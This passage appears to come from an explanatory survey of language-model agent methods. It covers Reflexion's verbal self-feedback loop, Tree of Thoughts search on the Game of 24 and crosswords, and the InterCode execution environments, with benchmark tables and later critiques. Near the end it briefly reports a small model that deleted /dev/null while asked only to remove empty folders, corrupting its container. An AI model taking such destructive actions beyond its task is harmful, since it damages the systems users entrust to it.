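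Noah Shinn of Northeastern University led the work, with two colleagues from Northeastern, one from MIT, and Narasimhan and Yao from Princeton. Princeton's clearest contribution is the ReAct agent that Reflexion runs in the ALFWorld tests, with the worked examples from the ReAct paper. In his thesis, Yao thanks "Noah" as one of his mentees and presents Reflexion as a way for ReAct agents to learn from experience.

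### How the notes work

1. An *actor*, a language model prompted with ReAct or chain of thought, attempts the task and produces a trajectory.
2. An *evaluator* scores the trajectory. It can be a fixed rule, a set of software tests or another call to a language model.
3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a new note on what went wrong and what to do differently.
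4. The scaffold adds the note to a small memory, resets the environment and starts the next attempt with the notes in the actor's prompt.

The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out. The memory holds only the last one to three notes so that the prompt fits within the model's input limit.

The model's weights stay fixed between attempts, and only its memory, mem, changes. In ReAct's notation, the policy π(aₜ | cₜ) becomes π(aₜ | cₜ, mem). Shinn and colleagues call this "verbal" reinforcement learning. A score of zero after 30 actions doesn't show which action was the mistake, so the model writes its guess in the note.

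### One game, two attempts

In one ALFWorld game, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, which fails, it searches the drawers and then finds a mug on desk 1. The description of desk 1 also lists a desk lamp, but the agent takes the mug and writes that it must now look for a lamp, starting with desk 1. Its command to go to desk 1 has no effect because it is already there. It then moves to desk 2, which has no lamp, writes that it has found one, and tries twice to turn it on.

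In its note, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that next time it will go to desk 1, where the lamp was. On the second attempt it goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp and completes the task.

The diagnosis was wrong about the order, since the agent took the mug first again when it won. The note helped by recording the lamp's location, which was only useful because the game restarted with everything in the same place. Some of what a Reflexion agent learns is therefore the layout of one particular room. This resembles the memorising of the early text-game agents, although it takes one attempt instead of thousands. Shinn and colleagues write that one of the two main ways memory helps in ALFWorld is by letting the agent spread its search of a room over several attempts.

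### The three main tests

| Test | Model | Without notes | With notes | What the evaluator used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 games | GPT-3 | about 75% | 97% | The game's own signal of success, plus a rule for spotting failure |
| HotpotQA, 100 questions | GPT-4 with ReAct | 39% | 51% | The correct answer |
| HumanEval, Python | GPT-4 | 80.1% | 91.0% | Tests that the model wrote itself |

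On ALFWorld, the agent completed 130 of the 134 games within 12 rounds of attempts, 22 percentage points more than ReAct alone. The ReAct baseline could also retry, but without notes, and it stopped improving after six or seven attempts. The 22-point difference therefore measures what notes add to plain retries, and isn't a comparison with ReAct's 71% from 2022, which came from single attempts. The game signals only that a task is complete, so the researchers needed a way to recognise failure. Their rule stopped an attempt if the agent repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions. They also tried having a language model judge the attempt.

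After each attempt, the HotpotQA agent learned whether its answer exactly matched the dataset's label, and it kept trying until it had failed three times in a row. Shinn and colleagues report a gain of 20 percentage points, but the gain varied by model. With ReAct, GPT-4 gained 12 points and text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, gained 25 (from 30% to 55%). When GPT-4 was given the right Wikipedia passages and only had to reason about them, Reflexion raised its accuracy from 68% to 80%. The researchers also tested showing the model its previous attempt without a note, and found that adding the note raised accuracy by another eight points.

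HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems. The model writes a function from a description, and hidden tests decide whether it is correct. Before submitting a function, the Reflexion agent wrote up to six tests of its own, ran the function on them, and wrote a note if any failed. The 11-point gain on HumanEval is the largest of the programming results. On 40 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode, the success rate doubled from 7.5% to 15%, or from three problems to six.

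### Where it didn't help

On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues blame the model's tests. The agent submitted programs that passed all of them, but 16.3% of these programs were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. This explains why there was little to gain, but not why the score fell, because a model with only one attempt would have submitted the same wrong programs. A better explanation is that the tests often rejected correct programs. On MBPP, 59% of the programs that failed the tests were correct, and the agent then revised them.

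The appendix reports a failure on WebShop. The researchers ran a ReAct agent with Reflexion on 100 shopping requests and stopped after four rounds because the agent showed no sign of improving and its notes weren't useful. They concluded that Reflexion can't solve tasks that need a lot of exploration, and pointed to the difficulty of finding good search queries. WebShop's own experiments suggest another cause, because the search results usually included a suitable product and the agents failed to pick it.

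The model also has to be strong enough. StarChat-beta, a small open model, solved 26% of HumanEval with or without Reflexion.

Another experiment measured the effects of the tests and the notes separately, using GPT-4 on 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With tests but no written notes, it still solved 60%. With notes but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it had no signal to stop editing a correct program. With both, it solved 68%. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, but the drop without tests fits what other researchers soon found.

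### Oracle feedback and self-correction

*Oracle feedback* is information about an answer's correctness that an agent wouldn't have in real use. In *intrinsic self-correction*, the model reviews its work without outside help and decides whether to change it. Output from running code falls between the two because it comes from outside the model but is available in real use.

Reflexion's HotpotQA result depends on oracle feedback, which tells the model whether its answer was correct. Even learning only that an answer is wrong can reveal a lot. One example in the appendix asks whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been in more bands. The model answered Doherty and was told this was wrong. On the next attempt it credited both men with seven bands, still concluded that Craig had been in more, and was marked correct. Yao's thesis describes a similar use of feedback in InterCode's "Try Again"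 strategy, which stops when the reward reaches 1.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the benefit remains without the oracle. The model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again, up to twice. In the oracle condition, it stopped as soon as the answer was correct, while in the other it had to decide for itself when to stop. The tests were GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions) and the same 100 HotpotQA questions that Shinn and colleagues had used, but without access to Wikipedia.

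| Accuracy, % | First answer | With oracle | Two rounds without oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose with the oracle and fell without it. The oracle helped mainly by preventing the model from replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. Without it, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on GSM8K about three-quarters of the time, and its changes made answers worse more often than better. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't reliably judge their own reasoning.

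Huang and colleagues list Reflexion among the methods that relied on oracle labels. That is fair for HotpotQA, but only partly fair for ALFWorld, where the game reports success to any player, and not fair for HumanEval, where the agent used its own tests. They accept running code as legitimate feedback. They also asked researchers to compare such methods with baselines that use similar amounts of computation, because a method that calls the model five times should do better than one that calls it once.

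### What a plain retry achieves

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, made that comparison for HumanEval. They were also at Princeton, and Narasimhan commented on a draft. They ran Reflexion's published code alongside three very simple strategies, each of which stops once a program passes the example tests in the problem description:

- *Retry* asks the same model again, up to five times in all, with the randomness setting (temperature) at zero. The answers still vary slightly.
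- *Warming* does the same but raises the temperature gradually to 0.5.
- *Escalation* starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones after each failure.

The table gives the average accuracy over five runs and the cost of one run through all 164 problems.

| | GPT-4 of April 2024 | GPT-4 of June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89.6%, $1.93 | 86.5%, $2.94 |
| Reflexion | 87.8%, $3.90 | 80.2%, $8.29 |
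| Retry | 92.0%, $2.51 | 88.8%, $3.95 |
| Warming | 93.2%, $2.45 | 90.6%, $3.88 |
| Escalation (several models) | 85.0%, $0.27 | 87.6%, $0.42 |

Reflexion cost more than retry and warming and solved fewer problems. Its results overlapped with those of a single attempt when using the newer GPT-4, but with the older one, its best run was worse than the worst run of a single attempt. False alarms from the tests Reflexion writes for itself may again be the reason, since the simple strategies relied on the examples supplied with each problem.

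The published score of 91.0% also covered only 161 of the 164 problems. Shinn and colleagues left out three that have no example tests, and did not report this. Counting all three as failures would lower the score to about 89.3%. The baseline changed more, from 80.1% for GPT-4 alone in the Reflexion paper to at least 86.5% in the new runs, perhaps because the model versions and prompts differed.

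Kapoor and colleagues called the value of reflection for programming an open question. They thought it might help on problems harder than those in HumanEval, where a single attempt already succeeds nearly 90% of the time. They did not rerun ALFWorld, where the original baseline already had retries.

### Reflection in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the original loop. *MAR* (2025), for example, extended it to several agents and kept HotpotQA and HumanEval as tests. Reasoning models also review their work within a single answer, without a scaffold to prompt them. According to *First Try Matters* (2025), these reviews mostly confirm the first answer and add little accuracy for their length, although they are useful as training examples. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), repeated reflection on competition mathematics sometimes raised the success rate sharply and sometimes left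 it unchanged or lowered it.

Most newer tests of retrying include a plain retry without reflection, which Kapoor and colleagues had found missing. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models had to write original test questions. Every model did better on a second attempt, but simply asking again worked about as well as some of the reflection prompts. When models failed again, they made the same type of mistake about 85% of the time.

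In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Yuvraj Verma (2026; not the Mudit Verma who tested ReAct) tested the components of a retry separately on an extended version of MBPP. Three small versions of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder had up to eight retries per problem.

| Problems solved, % | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attempt from scratch | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Model sees its failed program | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
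| Also sees the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Also writes a diagnosis | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

For the two smaller models, starting afresh worked best, and it used the fewest tokens at every size. Verma attributes this to anchoring. A model that saw its failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when it started afresh. Writing a diagnosis reduced the anchoring slightly, but at 7B it added a statistically insignificant 0.8 points and took two and a half times the output. The penalty for seeing the failed program shrank as the models' first attempts got better, so these results may not carry over to much stronger models.

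*DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on writing programs that solve large planning problems by a prescribed method. A program checked the solutions, partly against a stored optimum, and a language model inspected the code. Of 972 first attempts, 119 failed. One retry with a written diagnosis did much better than one fresh attempt, fixing 94 of these failures rather than 67. After ten attempts the gap had nearly closed, with 117 failures fixed by retries with a diagnosis and 110 by fresh attempts.

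The benefit depended on what the feedback contained. The next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases when the inspector had named a fault in the method, compared with 25 of 64 when the agent learned only that its solution wasn't good enough.

In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 had to cut a set of pieces from as little stock as possible. Its program found the best solution, 87 stock pieces, but labelled it optimal without proving this. After reading the inspector's explanation, the model added the missing check. Without reflection, it repeated the fault in all ten attempts. This model produced nearly all the faults of this kind. If such faults had counted as passes, reflection's lead after one retry would have shrunk from 27 cases to 8. Cheng and colleagues also gave the reflecting agent its previous program, so they can't separate the effect of the note from that of the old code.

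Another approach trains the lessons into the model's weights instead of keeping them in notes. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Agent-Reflex* that in Reflexion the model that failed also writes the critique, so it rarely questions a plausible but false result from a tool. They built 557 simulated environments with deliberately unreliable tools and extracted 1,170 rules for recovering from errors by comparing successful and failed attempts by nine models. They used the rules to generate corrected trajectories, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on those trajectories with the rules removed from the inputs, so that it would learn to recover without a note. After further reinforcement learning, it averaged 58.6 on five tests of tool use, ahead of the other reflection methods they compared.

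## Tree of Thoughts: search over partial solutions

After a failure, a Reflexion agent starts the whole task again. For many problems, going back one step would be enough, but a language model writes from left to right and can't take back what it has written. If the first step of a chain of thought is wrong, the later steps build on the mistake. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu et al., 2023) uses a scaffold to get around this. The model proposes several next steps and rates them, and the scaffold continues only from the best ones.

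A "thought" here is one step of a partial solution, such as an equation or a word in a crossword. There is usually no outside environment, so the scaffold can drop a bad step and lose only the computation that went into it.

### Problem solving as search

The idea dates from the early days of artificial intelligence in the 1950s, when Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began to describe problem solving as a search through a tree. Each node is a partial solution, and each branch is an operation that changes it. Even small problems can have too many branches to try every one, so the solver needs *heuristics*, rules of thumb about which branches look promising.

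In Tree of Thoughts, the search heuristic is a language model that judges each partial solution by reasoning about it in words. This takes no extra training, and the judgements only need to be good enough to guide the search. By contrast, programmers wrote the heuristics for the chess computer Deep Blue, and the Go program AlphaGo learned its own in training.

### Four choices

A state s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ] consists of the problem x followed by the thoughts so far. Applying the method to a new kind of problem requires four choices.

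The first is the size of a thought. It must be small enough for the model to generate varied, sensible candidates and large enough for the model to judge. A whole book is too big, and a single token is usually too small.

The second is how to generate candidates. The scaffold can send the same prompt several times, which works for long thoughts because two paragraphs are rarely identical. For short thoughts, asking for a list in one call works better because it helps the model avoid repeating itself.

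The third is how to judge states. The model can rate each one separately, with a number or a label, or it can compare several and vote for the best. Rating works when the model can look a few steps ahead. Voting is better for qualities such as coherence, which are hard to score one state at a time. In either case, the scaffold can prompt the model several times and combine the answers.

The last choice is the search algorithm. *Breadth-first search* moves all the surviving states forward together and keeps the b best at each step, a version that computer scientists usually call beam search:

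```
states = [the problem]
repeat T times:
    candidates = []
    for each state in states:
        for each next thought the model generates:
            add (state + thought) to candidates
    rate every candidate
    states = the b best-rated candidates
write the answer from the best-rated state
```

*Depth-first search* follows the most promising branch to its end and turns back when a state looks hopeless:

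```
explore(state, step):
    if step > T:
        record the answer from this state and return
    for each next thought, most promising first:
        if the rating of (state + thought) is above the threshold:
            explore(state + thought, step + 1)
```

*Pruning* means skipping a low-rated state, and *backtracking* means returning to an earlier one. An ordinary chain of thought is a tree with a single branch.

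| | Game of 24 | Creative writing | Mini crosswords |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thought | An equation | A plan for the passage | A word in the grid |
| Candidates | Listed together | Five sampled separately | Listed together, in five calls |
| Judging | Three ratings per state | Five votes | Can each remaining clue still be filled? |
| Search | Breadth-first, five states kept | Breadth-first, one state kept | Depth-first, up to 100 steps |

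### One game in three steps

In the Game of 24, the player gets four numbers and has to make 24 from them by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. Take 4, 9, 10 and 13. Each step combines two numbers into one, so a solution takes three steps. The model might list these six possibilities for the first:

| First step | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
|---|---|---|
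| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes, 4 × (10 − 4) |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes, 6 × (13 − 9) |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes, 4 × (9 − 3) |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | No |
| 10 + 13 = 23 | 4, 9, 23 | No |

The model doesn't see the last column. It tries a few combinations of each set of remaining numbers, considers whether the numbers are far too big or too small, and rates the set "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The scaffold combines three such ratings for each set and keeps the five best states. Some dead ends will survive, which does no harm as long as a workable state survives too.

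In the second step, the model proposes continuations for all five states. From 6, 9 and 13, it might suggest 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4 and 6, or 13 − 6 = 7, which leaves 7 and 9. The first pair should be rated "sure" because 4 × 6 = 24, and the second "impossible". The third step is 4 × 6 = 24, and the model then combines the three equations into (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of GPT-4's chains of thought in the Game of 24 had already failed by the end of the first step, for example by starting with "4 + 9".

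### The results of May 2023

The games came from a website that ranks 1,362 games by how long people take to solve them. In May 2023, Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on games 901 to 1,000, which are relatively hard.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Most common answer from 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Direct answer with up to ten revisions | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
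| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, one state kept | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, five states kept | 74% |

The best of 100 chains is the fairest baseline for Tree of Thoughts, though people usually quote the 4.0%. "Best of 100" counts a game as solved if any of the 100 answers is right, so it relies on oracle feedback, as do the revisions. But anyone can check an answer in this game with a calculator, so a user could run 100 chains and pick out a correct one. Tree of Thoughts did about as well when it kept one state and solved 25 more games when it kept five, a lead too large to attribute to chance.

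The appendix compares the costs per problem:

| | Tokens generated | Tokens in prompts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, best of 100 direct answers | 1,800 | 1,000 | $0.13 |
| Game of 24, best of 100 chains | 6,700 | 2,200 | $0.47 |
| Game of 24, Tree of Thoughts | 5,500 | 1,400 | $0.74 |
| Creative writing, direct answer | 900 | 400 | $0.06 |
| Creative writing, chain of thought | 900 | 400 | $0.07 |
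| Creative writing, Tree of Thoughts | 4,000 | 2,900 | $0.32 |

The cost listed in the third row doesn't match its token counts. GPT-4 cost $0.06 per thousand generated tokens and $0.03 per thousand prompt tokens at the time, and these prices reproduce every other row to within a cent. For this row they give $0.37, half the listed cost. The prompt figure is probably missing a digit, since 14,000 tokens would bring the total to $0.75. A higher prompt count would also make sense because the scaffold sends a new prompt for every proposal and rating. If the listed cost is right, the same money would have bought about 157 chains instead of 100, a comparison the paper doesn't include.

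### Crosswords

Each crossword is a five-by-five grid with five clues across and five down. After each word is added, the scaffold works out which letters are fixed in the remaining clues, and the model judges whether each clue can still be filled. For example, if the first row is "tasks" and the second is "motor", the first column must begin with "tm". The model judges that no such word fits the column's clue, "to heap", so the search backtracks.

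| % correct, 20 puzzles | Letters | Words | Whole puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7 | 14 | 0 |
| Chain of thought | 40.6 | 15.6 | 1 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 78 | 60 | 20 |
| The same, with the best state picked by an oracle | 82.4 | 67.5 | 35 |
| Without pruning | 65.4 | 41.5 | 5 |
| Without backtracking | 54.6 | 20 | 5 |

Tree of Thoughts solved four of the 20 puzzles. It also found the solutions to three more but submitted the wrong grids, because the scaffold always submits the most complete grid it has found.

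Pruning helped on the whole, though GPT-4 sometimes pruned correct grids. For example, it mistook "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling. Without pruning, the search reached four correct grids, including three that the normal search had missed, but submitted only one.

The version without backtracking could overwrite earlier words but had only 20 steps, while the full method had 100. The shorter search may therefore explain some of the drop in correctly solved words from 60% to 20%.

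### Creative writing and ordinary questions

For the writing task, the model received four random sentences and had to write four paragraphs, each ending with one of them. It wrote five plans, voted for the best, wrote five passages from that plan and voted again. Some of the paper's authors then compared 100 pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced each passage. They preferred Tree of Thoughts in 41 cases and chain of thought in 21, and found the other 38 similar.

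GPT-4 scored coherence from 1 to 10, giving an average of 7.56 to Tree of Thoughts, 6.93 to chain of thought and 6.19 to direct answers. When the model repeatedly revised its direct answers, their average rose to 7.67, slightly above Tree of Thoughts on this task.

Yao and colleagues also tried a general version of the method on 100 questions each from two existing datasets. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, it scored 90% against 86% for chain of thought. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, it scored 83% against 82%. These differences, of four questions and one, could easily be due to chance. Yao and colleagues recommended the method for problems that chain of thought handles poorly, and estimated that it could generate 5 to 100 times as many tokens.

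### Tasks that suit a tree

The three main tasks were new to language-model research, and Yao and colleagues chose them because GPT-4 did badly on them without search. Choosing tasks this way is reasonable for showing that search can help, but it doesn't show how often search will help.

The Game of 24 is close to ideal for the method because it takes three steps, many dead ends are easy to recognise, and the final answer is easy to check. Four numbers allow only 1,152 possible paths, according to *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, a study discussed below, so an ordinary program can try them all in well under a second. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) calculated that a well-designed search could skip an average of 88.2% of the states.

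People also supplied much of the structure by deciding that a thought should be one equation, writing the prompts for proposing and rating thoughts, and programming the conversion of crossword words into letter constraints. The baselines got worked examples but none of this structure. The result therefore reflects both GPT-4 and a search procedure that people had tailored to each task.

Later scores for the method on the Game of 24 vary widely. *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 with Tree of Thoughts solved 41% of 100 randomly chosen games, which should have been easier on average than the original 100. With GPT-4o, *MDToC* (2025) reports 88%, compared with 9% for chain of thought, while *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (Parashar, Olson and colleagues, 2025) reports 62%, compared with 14%. The details of the implementation therefore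 matter a great deal, but both GPT-4o tests confirm that search helps on this game.

Parashar and colleagues tested the method on ten other tasks, with much less success. GPT-4o's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 52.9% with chain of thought to 38.2% with Tree of Thoughts. On ProntoQA, a set of logic problems, it fell from 91.8% to 32.8%, although that test grades the written reasoning as well as the conclusion. In two planning tasks with the open model Llama 3.1-405B, Tree of Thoughts did well on short plans but fell behind chain of thought as the plans got longer. Parashar and colleagues suggest that small errors in proposing and choosing steps add up.

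The choice of search algorithm can matter as much as the decision to search. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran ten prompting strategies 30 times each on six tasks, including the original 100 Game of 24 puzzles, using the small model GPT-4.1 Nano. Breadth-first Tree of Thoughts averaged 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for chain of thought, 0.30 for ReAct and 0.31 for Reflexion, but it cost nearly 30 times as much as chain of thought. The depth-first version averaged 0.09, below the 0.13 for direct answers.

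### Is the limit in proposing steps or in judging them?

The method fails if the model never proposes a good step or if it proposes one but rates it badly. Yao and colleagues separated proposing from rating by giving the two jobs to different models.

| Proposes steps | Judges them | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

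Using a weaker judge lowered performance by ten points, compared with 43 for a weaker proposer, which suggests that proposing is the bottleneck. Chen, Wang and colleagues came to the same conclusion with open models of different sizes in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (October 2024).

| Game of 24, % solved | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Tree, 2B judge | Tree, 8B judge | Tree, 70B judge |
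|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model proposes | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 70B model proposes | 3.5 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 33.4 | 33.8 |

The tree did not help when the 8-billion-parameter model made the proposals. In the first two steps, most proposals were dead ends, even from the larger model. Small models also had trouble at the end, when they had to merge three equations into one and often copied an example from the prompt. On a logic puzzle about people who always lie or always tell the truth, the tree raised the larger model's score from 40% to 52%, again with no difference between the 8B and 70B judges.

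Chen, Wang and colleagues recommend pairing a large proposer with a small judge to save money. Their results support using an 8B judge, since the 70B model was hardly better at judging. With a 2B judge, however, the tree lost its lead over chain of thought, even though the 70B model still proposed the steps. In a test with artificial judges of set accuracy, more accurate judges produced higher success rates.

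An earlier study, *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024), focused on the judge. It compared tree search with *re-ranking*, in which the model writes several complete answers and the judge picks one. The tasks were writing database queries and solving GSM8K problems with short programs. The researchers built a judge that had access to the correct results, then reversed its scores a set share of the time.

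Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the judge was right 80% of the time or less, and did better only when the judge's accuracy reached about 90%. GPT-4-Turbo, the best real judge tested, could distinguish a correct program from a wrong one 94% of the time on GSM8K but only about 76% of the time on the database queries. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long. The 90% figure comes from one 13-billion-parameter proposer and a more elaborate search than the Princeton one, so it may not hold elsewhere. But it makes sense that tree search needs a better judge, since it relies on the judge at every step and re-ranking does so only once.

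Potatmitis and colleagues found the same dependence in the Game of 24 itself. When they replaced the model's ratings with correct ones, all three search methods they tried solved more games and scored more consistently from run to run.

### Other tree searches, and search on the web

Several groups had similar ideas in the spring of 2023. Jieyi Long published a system also called "Tree-of-Thought" in the same month as the Princeton paper and tested it on Sudoku, with a program checking each partial grid against the rules. RAP (Reasoning via Planning), by Shibo Hao and colleagues, had the model predict the state each action would lead to. It used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which estimates the value of a branch from repeated trial runs through it. Yao and colleagues argued that RAP's tasks were simpler and that it was tied to one search algorithm. But the added prediction can help. With Llama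 3.1-8B on a block-stacking task, Parashar and colleagues measured 46.8% for RAP, 13.9% for Tree of Thoughts and 3.5% for chain of thought.

Other researchers extended tree search to agents that act. Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), by Andy Zhou and colleagues, combined Monte Carlo tree search with ReAct's thoughts and actions and Reflexion's notes. Its tests included WebShop. In 2024, Jing Yu Koh and colleagues used tree search for agents that work in a web browser.

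A scaffold can copy a list of numbers and return to it at any time, but backtracking is harder on a website, which may have changed by the time the agent wants to return. Koh's agent backtracked by resetting the site and repeating its earlier actions. That works on a simulated site, but on a real one the agent can't undo a purchase or a sent email, so it has to limit its search to harmless steps or predict the result of an action without taking it.

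The idea has since spread well beyond puzzles. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) cites systems that use it for chip-design code, translation, recommendations and automated machine learning.

### Search inside a single chain

Yao and colleagues suggested training models to weigh alternatives themselves. Developers have since done something close to this. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, from early 2025, learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Such a model can write that an approach isn't working and try another. It chooses when to backtrack, and the failed attempt stays in the text. Developers don't have to define a thought or write a rating prompt for each task, as they do with Tree of Thoughts.

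*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the search trees implicit in such reasoning from models playing a game against each other. Models that searched more won more often. This also held when comparing GPT-OSS-120B at two levels of reasoning effort, so the difference wasn't only that better models search more. The planning was still short-sighted.

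Searching in one long chain isn't always the best use of computation. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compared this kind of backtracking with sampling many separate short answers and choosing the best. Backtracking did better on Sudoku but worse on Countdown, which is similar to the Game of 24 but has a varying target number.

Models can also learn this ability without reinforcement learning. *TSLM* (2026) describes one that learned by imitating complete search trees written out as text. It solved 100% of its Game of 24 problems, compared with 17% for a baseline. In grid mazes larger than those it had trained on, it succeeded 91.5% of the time, compared with 42.7% for Tree of Thoughts.

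Moving the search into the model makes it harder to inspect, because a reasoning model produces no log of why it kept or dropped each state. In Tree of Thoughts, the scaffold keeps or drops a state based only on its rating, so the log records the true reason for each of those decisions, though not for the rating itself. Yao and colleagues presented readable thoughts as an advantage of their method, and in this respect their claim is stronger than the similar one for ReAct.

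### The Game of 24 without a tree

By early 2025, reasoning models could match the 2023 result with a plain prompt. Parashar and colleagues measured 77% for o1-mini and 73% for o1, compared with 62% for GPT-4o with Tree of Thoughts, which cost them about $60 to run on 100 games.

Models scored lower on harder games in other tests from that year. *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025) reports that o1 solved 73% of an easy set but only 27% of a harder one. In June 2025, Rahman and Mishra tested newer models on the same two sets in *A Fragile Number Sense*.

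| Games solved | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 65% |
| o3 | 85% | 22% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 62% | 32% |

The most common mistake was to declare that a game had no solution, although every game had one. On the harder set, the models sometimes got lost in very long chains of reasoning and made more arithmetic errors as they went on.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 74% from 2023. Rahman and Mishra put 25 games in a single prompt, so a model that wrongly gave up on one game became more likely to give up on the next. Their harder set is also small, with three of the 25 games appearing twice. They also didn't allow the models to write code, which would let them try every combination, as programs could long before language models. An instruction didn't stop o3 from using code, so they had to turn the feature off.

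The results also predate the models of 2026, and puzzles with four numbers are no longer much of a test. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 100% with a search that works forwards from the numbers and backwards from 24. *ChainSearch* (2026) uses a harder puzzle of the same kind, with six numbers and a variable target. Each problem has about 31 million ways to arrange the numbers, brackets and operations.

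## InterCode: writing code with feedback from running it

In Tree of Thoughts, the model judges its own partial solutions. Programmers can check much of their work by running it and reading the result or error message. Most tests of code-writing models in early 2023 did not let the model do this. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) turned existing tests into environments where an agent can run its code, read the output and try again.

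### What a one-shot test leaves out

Benchmarks such as HumanEval and MBPP usually score the first program the model writes. Yang and colleagues objected that a single typo can spoil the whole answer because the model can't go back, that the model writes its code without access to the environment where it will run, and that a person has little opportunity to step in. Human programmers instead write a few lines, run them, look at the result and fix what went wrong.

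Several groups had already given models feedback from running code, as Reflexion did, but each used its own software, type of feedback and rules, so their results were hard to compare. InterCode was meant to be a shared test environment. In his thesis, Yao presents it as the natural complement to WebShop, because web tasks are hard to score, while code often comes with tests.

### Code as the action

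InterCode describes its tasks as a POMDP, as with the text games, but adds a set of instructions U. The agent receives an instruction, such as a question about a database. Each action is either code or the word "submit". The environment runs the code and returns the output or error message as the observation. When the agent submits, the episode ends and the environment computes the reward. As in WebShop, the success rate counts only episodes with a reward of exactly 1. Yang and colleagues also report the error rate, the share of actions the system couldn't run.

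InterCode keeps its state in a Docker container. Docker is a program that runs isolated systems called containers on an ordinary computer, each with its own files, programs and settings. Code inside a container normally can't affect anything outside it. A text file called a Dockerfile lists the steps for building the container, so other researchers can build the same one. Changes last from one turn to the next, and InterCode can restore the original state before a new task.

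The isolation is useful because models make destructive mistakes. Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, asked the small model Llama 3.1-8B to remove all empty folders from a directory. The model wrote the right command but added another that deleted /dev/null, a special file that many Linux programs depend on. This corrupted the container, and the software made a new one.

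### From a dataset to an environment

Converting an existing dataset requires a Dockerfile, a list of tasks and a reward function. Each task needs only a *query* (the instruction in ordinary English) and a *gold* entry (a reference answer or code that produces it). By default, the reward is 1 if the agent's output and its changes to the system exactly match those of the reference, and 0 otherwise. Researchers can replace this rule with their own.

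The agent's program then needs only two functions. One resets the environment for a new task, and the other runs an action and returns the observation, the reward and whether the episode is over. In the example on the PyPI page *The official InterCode benchmark package*, a person types the commands in the agent's place.

Yang and colleagues built three environments, each in fewer than 200 lines of code.

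| Environment | Source of the tasks | Tasks | What the reward compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | NL2Bash | 200 | The latest output and the changes to files |
| SQL | Spider | 1,034 | The latest output |
| Python | MBPP | 117 | The submitted function, using unit tests |

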